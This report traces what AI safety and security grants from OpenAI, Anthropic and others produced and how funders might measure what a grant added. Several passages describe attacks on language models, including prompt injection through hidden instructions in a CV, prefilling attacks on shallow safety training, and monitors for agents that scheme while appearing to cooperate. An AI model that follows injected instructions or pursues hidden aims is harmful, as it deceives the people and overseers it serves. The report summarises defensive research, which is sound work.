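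OpenAI also provided only part of the support. Princeton and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided the computers, and Qi had a Princeton fellowship. Two senior members of the team acknowledged grants from Princeton and Georgetown. The acknowledgement doesn't specify what the OpenAI grant paid for, but it names Qi and Panda, so the money probably covered their time or research costs.

The paper shows that the alignment programme allowed research on attacks, which OpenAI excludes from its cybersecurity grants. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the weakness could help people exploit it, but they argue that open investigation is worth the risk because developers need to understand the weakness to fix it.

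Other researchers have since studied the same problem in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), which looks at what happens inside a model when a harmful answer is already well under way. They inserted the marker that normally starts the model's turn into the middle of the answer, then read the model's internal activations there. These activations made it easy to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, much easier than activations at the answer's ordinary words did, and the difference grew as the answer got longer. Safety training may steer only the opening words, as Qi and colleagues suggest, but the model still carries information about harm much later, and developers could use it to stop the answer.

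*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides more direct evidence of use, because its researchers used Qi and colleagues' finding to evaluate their own training method. They compared it with direct preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For 200 unsafe answers, they measured how strongly each method suppressed each of the first 128 tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, well past the opening, suppression averaged 3.3 with the standard technique and 9.0 with the new one. Total suppression was about three times as high with the new method in all three models tested, and the models also became more resistant to prefilling.

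Almost two years after Qi and colleagues published, other researchers were still designing experiments around their result, which is good evidence that it was useful to the field. Showing that OpenAI or any other company changed how it trains its commercial models would still require a statement from the company or a test of its products.

### When the grant is a small part of the work

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also credits the alignment programme, but the connection is much weaker. It surveys technical questions that governments and companies need to answer to regulate AI well. It reports no experiments and tests no models, so it had no result that could embarrass OpenAI as a failed safety test could.

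The acknowledgements list the OpenAI grant under one author, identified as RS, who also had support from Stanford Data Science. Other authors had support from Google, Open Philanthropy, the NSF, the Sloan Foundation and several more, for a total of eleven sources. If each source counted the survey as its own output, their combined results would show eleven papers instead of one. Dividing the credit equally would give OpenAI a ninth of a paper if split among the nine authors who declared support, or an eleventh if split among the sources. Neither fraction means much, because RS may have written a large part of the survey or a single page.

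The survey's entry in a list of outputs should state only that OpenAI supported one of the contributors. The survey's subject is also fairly far from the technical directions OpenAI named in its call. A year-long grant to a person will often support work outside the original proposal, which can be good for the field, but a funder shouldn't present that work as the result it paid for.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* shows what credits can contribute on their own. Companies train models on judgements, made by people or other models, about which of two answers is better or safer. The judges follow written principles, but these often conflict or fail to settle the question, so the judges have to use discretion. The researchers proposed ways to measure how much discretion judges have and how they use it. They found that models trained on the judgements can apply the principles differently from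 how people applied them.

OpenAI gave the team credits for GPT-4o, its main model at the time, which the researchers say "enabled our experiments". Nearly all their other support came from governments and public bodies, including the Flemish government, the European Union, the NSF and a British research council, and one author had a fellowship from Apple. Public money could pay the salaries while OpenAI paid for the use of its model. The team's result is awkward for companies, including OpenAI, that present written principles as the basis of their models' behaviour. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the measurements describe the systems of early 2025. The method of measuring discretion could still be applied to newer models, although nobody has established whether other teams have done so.

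One paper isn't enough to estimate how many safety papers the credit programmes have supported. Anthropic and OpenAI know how many accounts received credits and could ask each recipient for a link to any publication when the credits expire.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began its first round in April 2024. It asked selected researchers for new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of advanced models. In *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Frontier Model Forum promised to announce the recipients that July and to put the results on the fund's website. The fund supported only research on models that companies had already released, so unlike the alignment grants, it was certain to pay for tests of real products, quite possibly those of its own backers.

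The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, posted in June 2025, lists two sets of tests that the fund helped to develop and that researchers completed earlier that year. One covers bacterial threats, and the other is the Virology Capabilities Test, by the nonprofit SecureBio. A search of the acknowledgements in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, found none that credits the fund, so tracing its output requires checking funders' announcements as well as researchers' acknowledgements.

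SecureBio wanted to know whether advanced models could help someone carry out dangerous work with viruses. Its test has 322 questions, some with images, about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. It draws on knowledge that specialists often learn in the lab rather than from textbooks. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model SecureBio tested in spring 2025, scored 43.8%.

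Among the outputs traced here, this result is the most uncomfortable for a funder, because OpenAI is one of the fund's backers and its model beat most of the experts at something that could help a person make a biological weapon. Answering a question about an experiment that has gone wrong is easier than doing the experiment, so the scores don't show that an amateur with o3 could grow a virus. But a company can use them as a warning sign when deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, and OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions from SecureBio before releasing it.

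The test serves the companies as well as the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists biology among the association's four areas of work, and its members would need such tests even without a grant programme. A high score can even be good publicity for a model's scientific ability. Still, SecureBio published a finding that a cautious sponsor might have preferred to keep quiet. It later won another award in the fund's second round, to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

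The 11 recipients in that round, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in December 2025, get about $455,000 on average. Apollo Research is building monitors that watch an agent's outward behaviour for signs of scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, is measuring what its project title calls the "Safety-Adversary Gap" in large language models, and the University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents might use sanctions to control one another's behaviour. Other recipients are working on biological threats. The California Institute of Technology, for example, is developing a way to detect dangerous proteins that imitate natural ones. Three more projects concern cybersecurity.

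No paper crediting the fund has turned up for this round either, but it is too soon to conclude much from that. The Forum announced the awards only eleven months ago, and a study of that size can easily take a year before peer review begins. Someone could use the list of recipients and titles to try again later, searching for each organisation's name with the main words of its project title and writing to the lead researcher if nothing appears. For the biology projects, they should ask whether a private result exists before recording a failure.

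### Programmes that still need tracing

The Alignment Project is even younger. The UK AI Security Institute announced the project's first 60 awards in the first half of 2026, and few of the funded projects can have finished. The institute has published the full list of recipients, which is the first step in tracing them. The most useful next step is to record what each team had published before its award, so that nobody later mistakes old work for a result of the grant.

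Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have a grant to test a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. They are testing it at a meaningful scale to find out whether researchers can use its predictability to steer a model towards safer behaviour. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed the method, so a paper that merely describes it would not count as a new output, but the test results would, even if they are negative.

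LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero would presumably continue this project whoever funded it, so it is hard to say which results came from the grant. Someone tracing them could look for the specific pieces that the award covers, such as the component that tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it.

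Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. They want to know, for instance, what happens when designers choose what an AI system remembers and forgets. Their results may be theorems, with no code or benchmark, and economics journals often take years to publish a paper. Judging the project after 12 months by its software and conference papers would make it look like a failure even if it succeeds.

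OpenAI says typical Alignment Project grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, so the number of papers per project is also a poor way to compare projects. A team that publishes two papers on £50,000 produces ten times as many per pound as a team that publishes four on £1 million, but the larger project might include experiments that nobody could run on a smaller budget.

Two older programmes are old enough to judge. One is Democratic Inputs to AI, under which OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI published summaries of the projects in January 2024 and set up a team to build on them. The recipients' names are public, so they are easy to trace. It is harder to find out whether OpenAI ever let one of these processes change a model's behaviour. A summary on the company's website isn't enough to show this.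 The evidence would have to be a rule that OpenAI adopted and that it attributes to the public's choices.

In July 2024, Anthropic invited outside organisations to develop new evaluations of AI models. The results will probably be hard to find by searching for papers, since a test of dangerous abilities may never be published as one. Some might appear in the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models, which often name the outside groups that supplied a test. Those reports are the place to start, followed by the websites of the groups they name. Until someone has checked these sources, what the call produced, if anything, remains unknown.

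### What fellowships add

Work from fellowships is harder to trace because the company contributes people as well as money. For its 2023 student fellowship, OpenAI planned to pay the computing and research money directly to students where it could, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend it. Students kept their own supervisors and contact with OpenAI's researchers was optional, so a resulting paper would be outside research in the ordinary sense.

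The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which began on 14 September 2026, involves the company more closely, because fellows work with OpenAI mentors. Fellows can share a workspace in Berkeley or work from elsewhere. Each is expected to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset, by 5 February 2027. That is a short time, under five months, so it favours people who arrive with a well-defined project. There are no results as of November 2026, but none are due yet.

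Anthropic's Fellows Program, which also provides mentors, has been running for longer. Its fellows led the work on an open-source tool, released in May 2025, that lets researchers trace the steps an open-weight model takes to reach an answer. The tool is a strong output because anyone can run it on models that Anthropic doesn't sell. It is also close to Anthropic's own research, since the company's staff had developed the underlying method.

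Working closely with a mentor is the main benefit of mentoring, but it is also the main difficulty in judging it. A mentor can stop a fellow from wasting two months on a question the company has already answered. But if the mentor chooses the topic and shares authorship, the paper is better described as joint work with the company than as independent research. Anyone tracing the results should record each author's employer at the time of the work and whether the fellow proposed the idea.

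Any such record should list separately where fellows work afterwards. If a company hires many of its former fellows, the programme is partly a recruitment tool, and the public loses independent researchers if those people would otherwise have stayed outside. If they join universities, governments or nonprofits, the company has trained people for the whole field. Companies could report where every fellow works one year later. Readers would need to interpret the percentages carefully, because in a group of 12, one person's decision changes the result by about eight percentage points.

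### What is known about each award

| Award | Traced output | Evidence of use | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alignment grants, about 50 awards | Qi and colleagues' paper; support for one author of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | Researchers used Qi and colleagues' finding as a yardstick in 2026 | The other recipients; papers from the Virginia and Oxford projects |
| OpenAI API credits | *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* | Not searched | How many safety papers relied on credits |
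| AI Safety Fund, work completed by June 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test; tests on bacterial threats | OpenAI put SecureBio's virology questions to o3 | Other first-round recipients and their results |
| AI Safety Fund, 11 awards announced December 2025 | No paper found that credits the fund | None found | Unfinished, private or unacknowledged work |
| Democratic Inputs to AI, 10 awards | OpenAI's summaries of the projects | OpenAI set up a team to build on them | Whether any project changed a model's behaviour |
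| Anthropic's call for evaluations, 2024 | Not searched | Not searched | Recipients, amounts and results |
| Alignment Project, first 60 awards | Not searched; most projects too young | Not searched | Results, including negative ones |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Open-source tool for tracing a model's steps | Not searched | The full list of outputs; where fellows work now |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not due until February 2027 | Too early | Outputs and later hiring |

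## Tracing what the security grants produced

Some results of security research are easier to check than a paper, because anyone can see whether a fault in public software has been fixed. OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program has run since June 2023. Its early grants went largely to research, but the money OpenAI has added since February 2026 comes as credits for using its models.

### The projects OpenAI named

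In the 2023 call, OpenAI suggested 16 project ideas, from sorting security alerts to moving old software into safer programming languages. It strongly preferred practical tools and wanted recipients to distribute their work for the widest public benefit. The first idea was to collect and label data from defenders for training security agents, which would help any company that trains agents, including OpenAI.

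A year later, OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) described eight projects: five at universities, two at companies, and one by an individual. OpenAI had funded 28 projects by March 2025 and has not described the other 20 in this way. It presented the eight as highlights, so they are probably better than average.

If the whole $1 million went to those 28 projects, the average award was about $36,000. That pays for one researcher for part of a year, so most published results will have had other funders too.

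Tax records help little in finding the other 20. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a listing for grant seekers, summarises the 2024 tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which shows 22 grants worth $7.61 million, the smallest of them $50,000. The security grants probably went through the operating company's accounts instead, because awards in steps of $10,000 would mostly fall below $50,000 and the programme's application form names the company, not the nonprofit. The return is more useful for the alignment grants, showing $950,000 each for Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, $524,000 for Stanford, $518,000 for Harvard and $1 million for the AI Safety Fund.

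### Berkeley: keeping instructions apart from data

The best-documented result comes from David Wagner's group at the University of California, Berkeley, which works on prompt injection. A program that uses a language model usually sends it a single block of text containing both the developer's instructions and outside material, such as an email or a CV. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in the outside material and the model follows it. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to get top marks from a screening program.

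In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence that puts instructions and data in separate channels. Their software marks the boundary with special symbols that outsiders can't produce, and deletes any imitations from the data. They train the model to respect the boundary. Half of the training examples are ordinary, and in the other half the data contains an extra instruction that the correct answer ignores.

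The researchers tested the defence on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama and one from the French company Mistral. With it, every handwritten attack they tried succeeded less than 2% of the time. One of the strongest worked 96% of the time on an unprotected Llama. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced that to 83%, and repeating the developer's instruction after the data, to 39%. With the new defence, the attack never worked. The model remained as useful as before, scoring 67.7% on a standard test of its answers, compared with 67.2% without protection.

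The defence was much weaker against attacks that a computer improves by trial and error. It cut the success rate of one such attack from 97% to 9%, but cut that of the strongest only from 97% to 58%. The strongest attack needs about 256,000 queries for each attempt, which is too many for a casual attacker but not for a determined one. Chen and colleagues say the defence is not fully secure. It also protects only programs that call a model, not chatbots, because chatbot users won't want to label which of their words are instructions.

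The link to the grant is fairly strong. The paper thanks OpenAI and covers the subject that OpenAI says it funded, though it does not name the programme, and OpenAI is one of nine sponsors. The funding did not limit the work to OpenAI's models. The method has to start from a model not yet trained to follow instructions, and the paper urges companies to make such models available for fine-tuning. That request applies to two of the sponsors, OpenAI and Google.

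OpenAI may also have benefited from the idea. Several months after the paper first appeared, other researchers published the "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the sources of a model's instructions by how much the model should trust them. Chen and colleagues consider it a more general version of their approach and report that OpenAI used it in a commercial model, GPT-4o mini. This does not prove that OpenAI got the idea from Berkeley. Even if OpenAI did, the public would have gained too, because OpenAI's rivals can also use the Berkeley code for free.

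### Dartmouth: making training data harder to recover

Adam Breuer's group at Dartmouth College studies attacks that reconstruct a model's private training data, such as photographs of patients, from its responses. Existing defences usually make the model less accurate or slower to train. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures* (Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence meant to avoid both problems by having the model discard details it doesn't need.

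Their design inserts extra layers into an image-recognition model. Each of these layers describes its input using as few features as possible, by finding the R that minimises:

½‖X − R ∗ Ω‖² + λ‖R‖₁

X is the input, Ω is a dictionary of visual features, and R records how strongly each feature is present. R ∗ Ω is the picture rebuilt from those features. The first term grows as the rebuilt picture differs more from the input, and the second grows as R uses more features. The number λ sets the balance between them. A higher λ makes R sparser, which leaves less for an attacker to recover.

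The researchers compared their design with nine alternatives, including a model with no defence, on five sets of images ranging from celebrity faces to medical scans. They assumed capable attackers, who in two of the three settings could read the model's internal outputs and had real examples of the training data. The new design was at least as accurate as the alternatives, and the attackers' reconstructions were between 1.1 and 18.3 times worse.

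The low end of that range is safer to rely on. A factor of 1.1 is an improvement of only about 10%, so in some comparisons the design was barely better than an existing defence. The high end depends on the measure of reconstruction quality. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 18.3 across all measures, but its introduction gives 720 for one of them.

This paper closely fits OpenAI's description of Breuer's project as a defence that doesn't sacrifice accuracy or efficiency, and it appeared three months before OpenAI published that description. But the link is only a good guess, based on a matching name and topic. Several members of the team worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which may also have supported the research. The team released its code, and the design has no connection with ChatGPT. OpenAI still listed the privacy of training data among its priorities for new grants in 2025.

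### Boston: measuring whether models can find flaws

OpenAI said it was supporting a group at Boston University to improve how well language models detect and fix flaws in code. The group had already measured how poorly models did this. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) gave eight models 228 pieces of code. The researchers wrote 48 of these by hand, took 30 from real open-source projects, and made the other 150 by altering existing examples in ways that should not have changed the answer.

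Half of the 48 handwritten examples contained a flaw and half were corrected versions, so guessing would get about 24 right. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model in the study, got 27 right when the researchers simply asked whether the code had a particular flaw. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it got 43 right. Someone could therefore make GPT-4 look strong or weak by choosing which score to quote.

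Changes as small as renaming a variable led GPT-4 to a wrong answer in 17% of cases, and Google's PaLM 2 in 26%. On code from real projects, the models often reported flaws that programmers had already fixed, and such false alarms waste users' time. Ullah and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for this work.

The paper is weak evidence of what the grant produced. It credits Red Hat, a software company, and the US National Science Foundation, but not OpenAI. It also measures the problem, while the grant was for reducing it, so the paper may be the work that won the grant rather than a result of it. Either way, OpenAI was willing to promote a group that had published unwelcome findings about its best model six months earlier.

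A later paper, published in 2025 by Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and others, is a better candidate. It describes a system of several AI agents that reproduces publicly recorded flaws, which helps defenders check whether a flaw is real. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in this field, lists the paper. The 2025 paper's acknowledgements would show whether OpenAI funded any of the work.

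The 2023 scores are out of date because the models have changed so much. In February 2026, OpenAI described models that could work on complex tasks by themselves for hours or days. The Boston test itself may stay useful for longer, because it is public and other people can run it on new models. Researchers still cite the study, for instance in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026), which also concerns reproducing known flaws, but a citation doesn't show that anyone has run the test again. Anyone who does will have to replace GPT-4, which the software uses to help mark the answers. When the original researchers checked 100 of GPT-4's judgements about the models' reasoning by hand, they found seven errors.

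### The other five projects

Of the other five, Mithril Security has the clearest public output. OpenAI says Mithril produced open-source tools and a white paper on running AI models inside protected hardware. The design is meant to let customers send data to an AI provider without anyone, including the provider's administrators, being able to read it. OpenAI is such a provider and could use the design, but so could its competitors and their customers.

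Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, the individual recipient, created a workshop and a free starter kit to teach journalists, students and investigators to use language models. He focused especially on training people who investigate atrocities. The project's results are the skills people gained, so counting papers would not capture them. An evaluator could ask former participants whether they still use the methods, and with which company's model.

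CoGuard, a software company, uses AI to find mistakes in how organisations configure their systems. OpenAI described the company's work but reported no results.

The last two projects concern agents. Alvaro Cardenas's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, planned to compare two types of agent that respond to intruders in a network. One type uses a general-purpose model like those OpenAI sells, and the other learns by trial and error in a simulated network. A fair comparison could show that the second type is better, so it would be worth finding out whether the group published one. At MIT, researchers were automating the decisions of a red team, which tests an organisation's systems by attacking them with permission. OpenAI bans offensive projects but evidently allows some work on attack methods when the purpose is defence.

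OpenAI ended its 2024 report on these projects by promoting ChatGPT, which it called one of the most popular tools among security professionals. The company said it had given many of them free ChatGPT Plus accounts. It then extended the offer to its business versions, starting with a research and education network in Uganda. Free accounts may well help people who can't afford a subscription, but they are product samples, and including them in a report on research grants makes it harder to see how much OpenAI spent on research.

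### From research grants to credits for defenders

In February 2026, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to the programme, ten times the original fund (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It wanted teams with "a proven track record" of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. This would exclude a doctoral student with a good idea but no track record, who could have won a grant in 2023.

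According to Grantable's copy of the programme's guidelines, OpenAI said it was changing the programme "to focus on large-scale deployment of our models to accelerate cyber defense". In its own announcement, OpenAI does not use that phrase but gives much the same purpose for the credits, to speed up the use of its models in defensive work.

OpenAI had not completely stopped offering research grants. In July 2026, it still told applicants that a small, well-executed project tends to have more impact than a big one "spread thin", and asked whether they wanted a full research grant or only credits. However, the most recent count of research awards found is 28, from March 2025.

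OpenAI announced the credits together with Trusted Access for Cyber, a system that gives approved people more freedom to use its models for security work. OpenAI designed it to spare legitimate defenders some of the restrictions meant to stop criminals. OpenAI says it uses clear criteria, such as identity checks, to decide who gets more advanced capabilities.

This access makes a security team more dependent on OpenAI than the credits do, because a team that loses ordinary credits can pay for the same model but may have no way to continue if it loses approval. Approved users must still follow OpenAI's usage policy, so approval does not give them the legal protection of a safe harbour.

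### How the first recipients use the credits

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named four initial recipients in April. Socket and Semgrep sell tools that protect the software supply chain, the ready-made components that programmers build into their products. Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with human experts who look for flaws. OpenAI did not say how much each received.

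The same announcement listed 17 companies that had signed up to support the effort, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Nvidia. OpenAI expects them to help it learn from real use and improve its safety systems. Large banks are also valuable customers for its models. OpenAI gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to the US and British government institutes that test AI models. This access more clearly serves the public, because the institutes can check what the model can do and whether its safeguards work.

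*Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* (Gooding, 2026) describes how Socket uses OpenAI's models to help flag suspicious code in software components. Programmers download these components from public registries, where criminals sometimes publish malicious ones. Socket scans each new component almost as soon as it appears. In an attack on Axios, a popular programming library, Socket says it identified the malicious component within six minutes of publication.

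The result is impressive, but the grant didn't produce it. Socket reported it in the same post that announced the award, and said it had been investing in this approach since before the programme existed. To show what the grant added, Socket would have to report how many malicious components it caught, and how quickly, before and after it received the credits.

Semgrep (2026) says that its product, which combines AI with fixed rules, finds up to eight times as many real flaws as language models do alone, with half as many false alarms. Because this compares the product with a model that has no rules, it does not show how much OpenAI's model contributes. Semgrep also says that users agree with 95% of the product's decisions about which warnings matter, but a busy programmer may accept a decision without checking it, so this figure does not measure accuracy.

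Semgrep mentions serious, previously unknown flaws that it found for customers, but not how many, or whether any were in software that the public uses. These details matter for judging the public benefit. Finding a flaw in a bank's private code helps the bank and its customers, whereas finding one in a free component that thousands of companies use, and telling its maintainers, helps everyone who installs the update.

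A commercial product can therefore serve the public. Socket protects people who don't pay for it whenever it warns a registry and the registry removes a malicious component. Anyone judging the programme should ask whether recipients must share what they find in public software, and how quickly. OpenAI set no such condition in its two announcements about the credits, though the programme's general rule is still that projects should benefit the public as widely as possible.

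### A billion dollars of access

OpenAI has since moved much further in the same direction. In May 2026 it launched Daybreak, a service that removes many of the filters that normally block security requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In August it divided the service into Daybreak Blue, for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for more sensitive tasks. In September, OpenAI's president announced $1 billion in support at a meeting of 300 security leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

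OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the money is for organisations with few resources, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The $1 billion is about 36 times the $27.5 million OpenAI had pledged for outside research on safety and security, not counting the $10 million in security credits. But it isn't research funding, and most of it isn't cash. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit against OpenAI's own products.

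Many water utilities run old systems with little money and few security staff. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. It says teams used this support to check their code, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked while the water kept running. OpenAI is also adding training through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports state and local governments. A utility with no security specialist needs that help, because a long list of possible flaws is useless to people who can't tell which ones are real.

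OpenAI's target for the programme is harder to defend. It wants recipients to use up the $1 billion within six months, or about $5.5 million a day. That measures how much they use OpenAI's models, so a utility that runs the same scan ten times contributes more to the target than one that runs it once and fixes what it finds. OpenAI says the ultimate goal is to fix flaws faster. In its announcement, it reports the number of approved organisations (2,000), partner products (more than 35) and attendees at a meeting of utilities, but not the number of flaws found, confirmed or fixed.

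Some of the support may also lead directly to sales. OpenAI separately offers every verified government body Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price and Daybreak Red at full price, so a town that accepts becomes a paying customer. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts such discounts towards the $1 billion. Organisations that apply for the subsidised credits are not guaranteed any, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

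### Telling public benefit from promotion

Four tests help to separate public benefit from promotion, and outsiders can carry out most of them.

The number of fixes that open-source maintainers accept is a useful measure of a security grant, because maintainers have no interest in OpenAI's sales and reject bad patches. Each accepted patch also leaves a dated public record. Suppose a recipient uses $100,000 in credits and gets 1,000 possible flaws from the model. The recipient's staff confirm 200 of them, and maintainers accept fixes for 80. The useful figure is 80, at $1,250 in credits per fix, though a press release could claim 1,000 flaws. If the recipient had sent all 1,000 reports to maintainers unchecked, and each of the 800 false ones took half an hour to dismiss, the programme would also have taken up 400 hours of volunteers' time. Recipients should therefore report how many flaws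 they found, how many they confirmed and how many were fixed.

**Are the tools open?** If the code is public, other defenders can use it and check the claims made about it. The code for all three university papers described above is public. Socket and Semgrep used the models inside products they sell, which gives outsiders less to examine. They could still publish a sample of their findings once the flaws are fixed.

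Researchers can check whether a tool works with a rival's model by giving models from several companies the same code, with known flaws. If the models all find roughly the same flaws, the tool is useful whichever one a defender buys. If OpenAI's model finds many more, recommending it is sound advice rather than just promotion. A company that wants this comparison has to add some cash to its credits to pay for the other models. Restricted models are harder to compare, since few outsiders can use them.

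One way to test whether a grant's benefit outlasts the credits is to check, a year after the award, whether the tool still runs and who is paying for it. This test is hard for a small nonprofit but easy for Socket and Semgrep, whose products already existed and have paying customers. When the credits go toward repairing a program, the fix stays in place without any further spending. That is the best argument for using credits on open-source software, where one fix can protect people who will never use OpenAI's products.

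| Work | Link to OpenAI's support | Open code | Works without OpenAI's models | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's defence against prompt injection | Paper thanks OpenAI | Yes | Yes | OpenAI used a similar method; no proven link |
| Dartmouth's privacy defence | Name and topic match | Yes | Yes | Not searched |
| Boston's test of eight models | Weak; paper credits other funders | Yes | Mostly; GPT-4 helps to mark answers | Cited in 2026; reruns not searched |
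| Mithril's secure hardware tools | OpenAI names the project | Yes | Not searched | Not searched |
| Work by Santa Cruz, MIT and CoGuard | OpenAI names the projects | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Bernadett-Shapiro's training kit | OpenAI names the project | Free tools | Not searched | Not searched |
| Socket and Semgrep | Both announced their awards | Commercial products | Not stated | Companies' own figures, not tied to the credits |
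| Calif and Trail of Bits | OpenAI names both | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Daybreak's subsidised access | OpenAI's own programme | Not applicable | No | No count of fixes in the announcement |

On these tests, the early research grants look better than the later credits, although they were far smaller. This may be partly because the university papers are two or three years old, while OpenAI named the first credit recipients only seven months ago. The later programme could still do more good if its $10 million in credits led to thousands of accepted fixes in widely used software, which would be worth more to the public than a few more papers. Outsiders could only tell if OpenAI or its recipients published the numbers.

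Someone other than the donor could also count the results. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, AI companies donated credits to the competing teams, but DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, set the tasks and published the scores. No donor could choose a task that suited its own model or leave out a disappointing result, and readers could compare the teams' results because every team faced the same tasks. The companies still got publicity, and the teams gained experience with the donors' models. A competition is less informative about daily work, where defenders have to decide what to examine and then persuade a busy maintainer to accept the fix.

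OpenAI could use the same division of labour for Daybreak without holding a competition. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center already works with the utilities in the pilot. It could agree on definitions of a confirmed flaw and a completed fix, collect each participant's figures and publish the totals without revealing which utility had which flaw. Anthropic also gives credits to defenders, through Project Glasswing, and could report its results under the same definitions. Utilities and maintainers choosing between the two offers could then compare how many flaws each had helped to fix.

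## Estimating what a grant added

Companies try to pick the strongest applicants, who often publish regardless of who funds them. A count of papers or repaired flaws therefore includes work that would have happened without the grant. Evaluators have to separate out that work to find the grant's additionality, which is what the money added.

Suppose 80 of 100 recipients publish a safety paper within two years, compared with 50 of every 100 rejected applicants. The grants seem to account for 30 of the 80. But if 70 of the recipients would have published anyway, the grants account for only 10, and the other 20 reflect the reviewers' skill in picking people. In general:

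gap between winners and losers = what the grant added + the winners' head start

Nobody can observe the 70, because a researcher either gets a grant or doesn't. Evaluators can estimate it by asking recipients, by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, or by choosing winners at random from qualified applicants.

### Asking the recipients

Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen helped run, funded Covid-19 research during the pandemic. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* describes grants of $10,000 to $500,000, with a decision within 48 hours of applying. The work had to be able to help with the pandemic within six months, but recipients could spend the money as they liked.

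The founders later surveyed the recipients. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said it sped up their work by "a few months". One recipient was the Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a spit test for the virus. Yale's School of Public Health could not fund the test in time, although the university had an endowment of over $30 billion.

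A survey like this works only if recipients know what they would have done without the grant and say so candidly. Gratitude or hope for another grant may lead them to call the money essential. RealKM (2021) reports that a large fraction of the grants went to people at top-twenty institutions, who are usually well placed to find other money. Their answers are easier to believe for a pandemic, when even a rich university could be too slow to provide funds, than for an ordinary year.

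The 64% also refers to projects, not to everything the researchers produced. Without the grants, many of these scientists would have spent the time on other research and published that. RealKM counts more than 356 papers that credit Fast Grants, but taking 64% of them, or about 228, would therefore overstate the number of extra papers. The grants may have added a lot to research on Covid and much less to science as a whole. A safety funder may aim to draw good researchers away from other subjects, but it should say so before it counts the papers.

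Answers from rejected applicants can provide a check on recipients' own accounts. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) covers an Austrian scheme that gives up to €175,000 for risky, early-stage research. Of 61 recipients, 56% said their project would not have happened without the grant and 30% were unsure. The evaluators also asked rejected applicants whether they had found money elsewhere for the same or a similar idea. Of the 203 who answered, 30 had, 26 had tried and failed, and 147 had not tried or preferred not to say.

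Most of the losing ideas therefore seem not to have received other funding, which supports what the winners said. But more than half of the losing applicants who looked for money elsewhere found it, so some winners probably underestimated their chances of doing the same.

AI companies could run such a survey almost immediately. For a $1,000 credit award, the most useful questions are factual, such as whether the recipient had already started the project, had applied elsewhere, or had a budget that could have covered the cost. Companies should ask rejected applicants the same questions a year later.

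### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

When reviewers score proposals and the money runs out at 80 points, an applicant with 81 is probably about as good as one with 79. If applicants just above the cutoff later publish more or less, on average, than those just below it, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that reviewers did not adjust scores to get their favourites funded, and it measures the effect only on borderline applicants. The effect on the strongest applicants could be much larger, or zero.

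*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, which implies that these researchers would have published about 14 papers without it. An earlier version of the study found similar results from an ordinary statistical comparison of winners and losers and from a comparison around the funding line. Jacob and Lefgren also found that a postdoctoral fellowship added about one paper, but for these more junior researchers that was an increase of about 20%.

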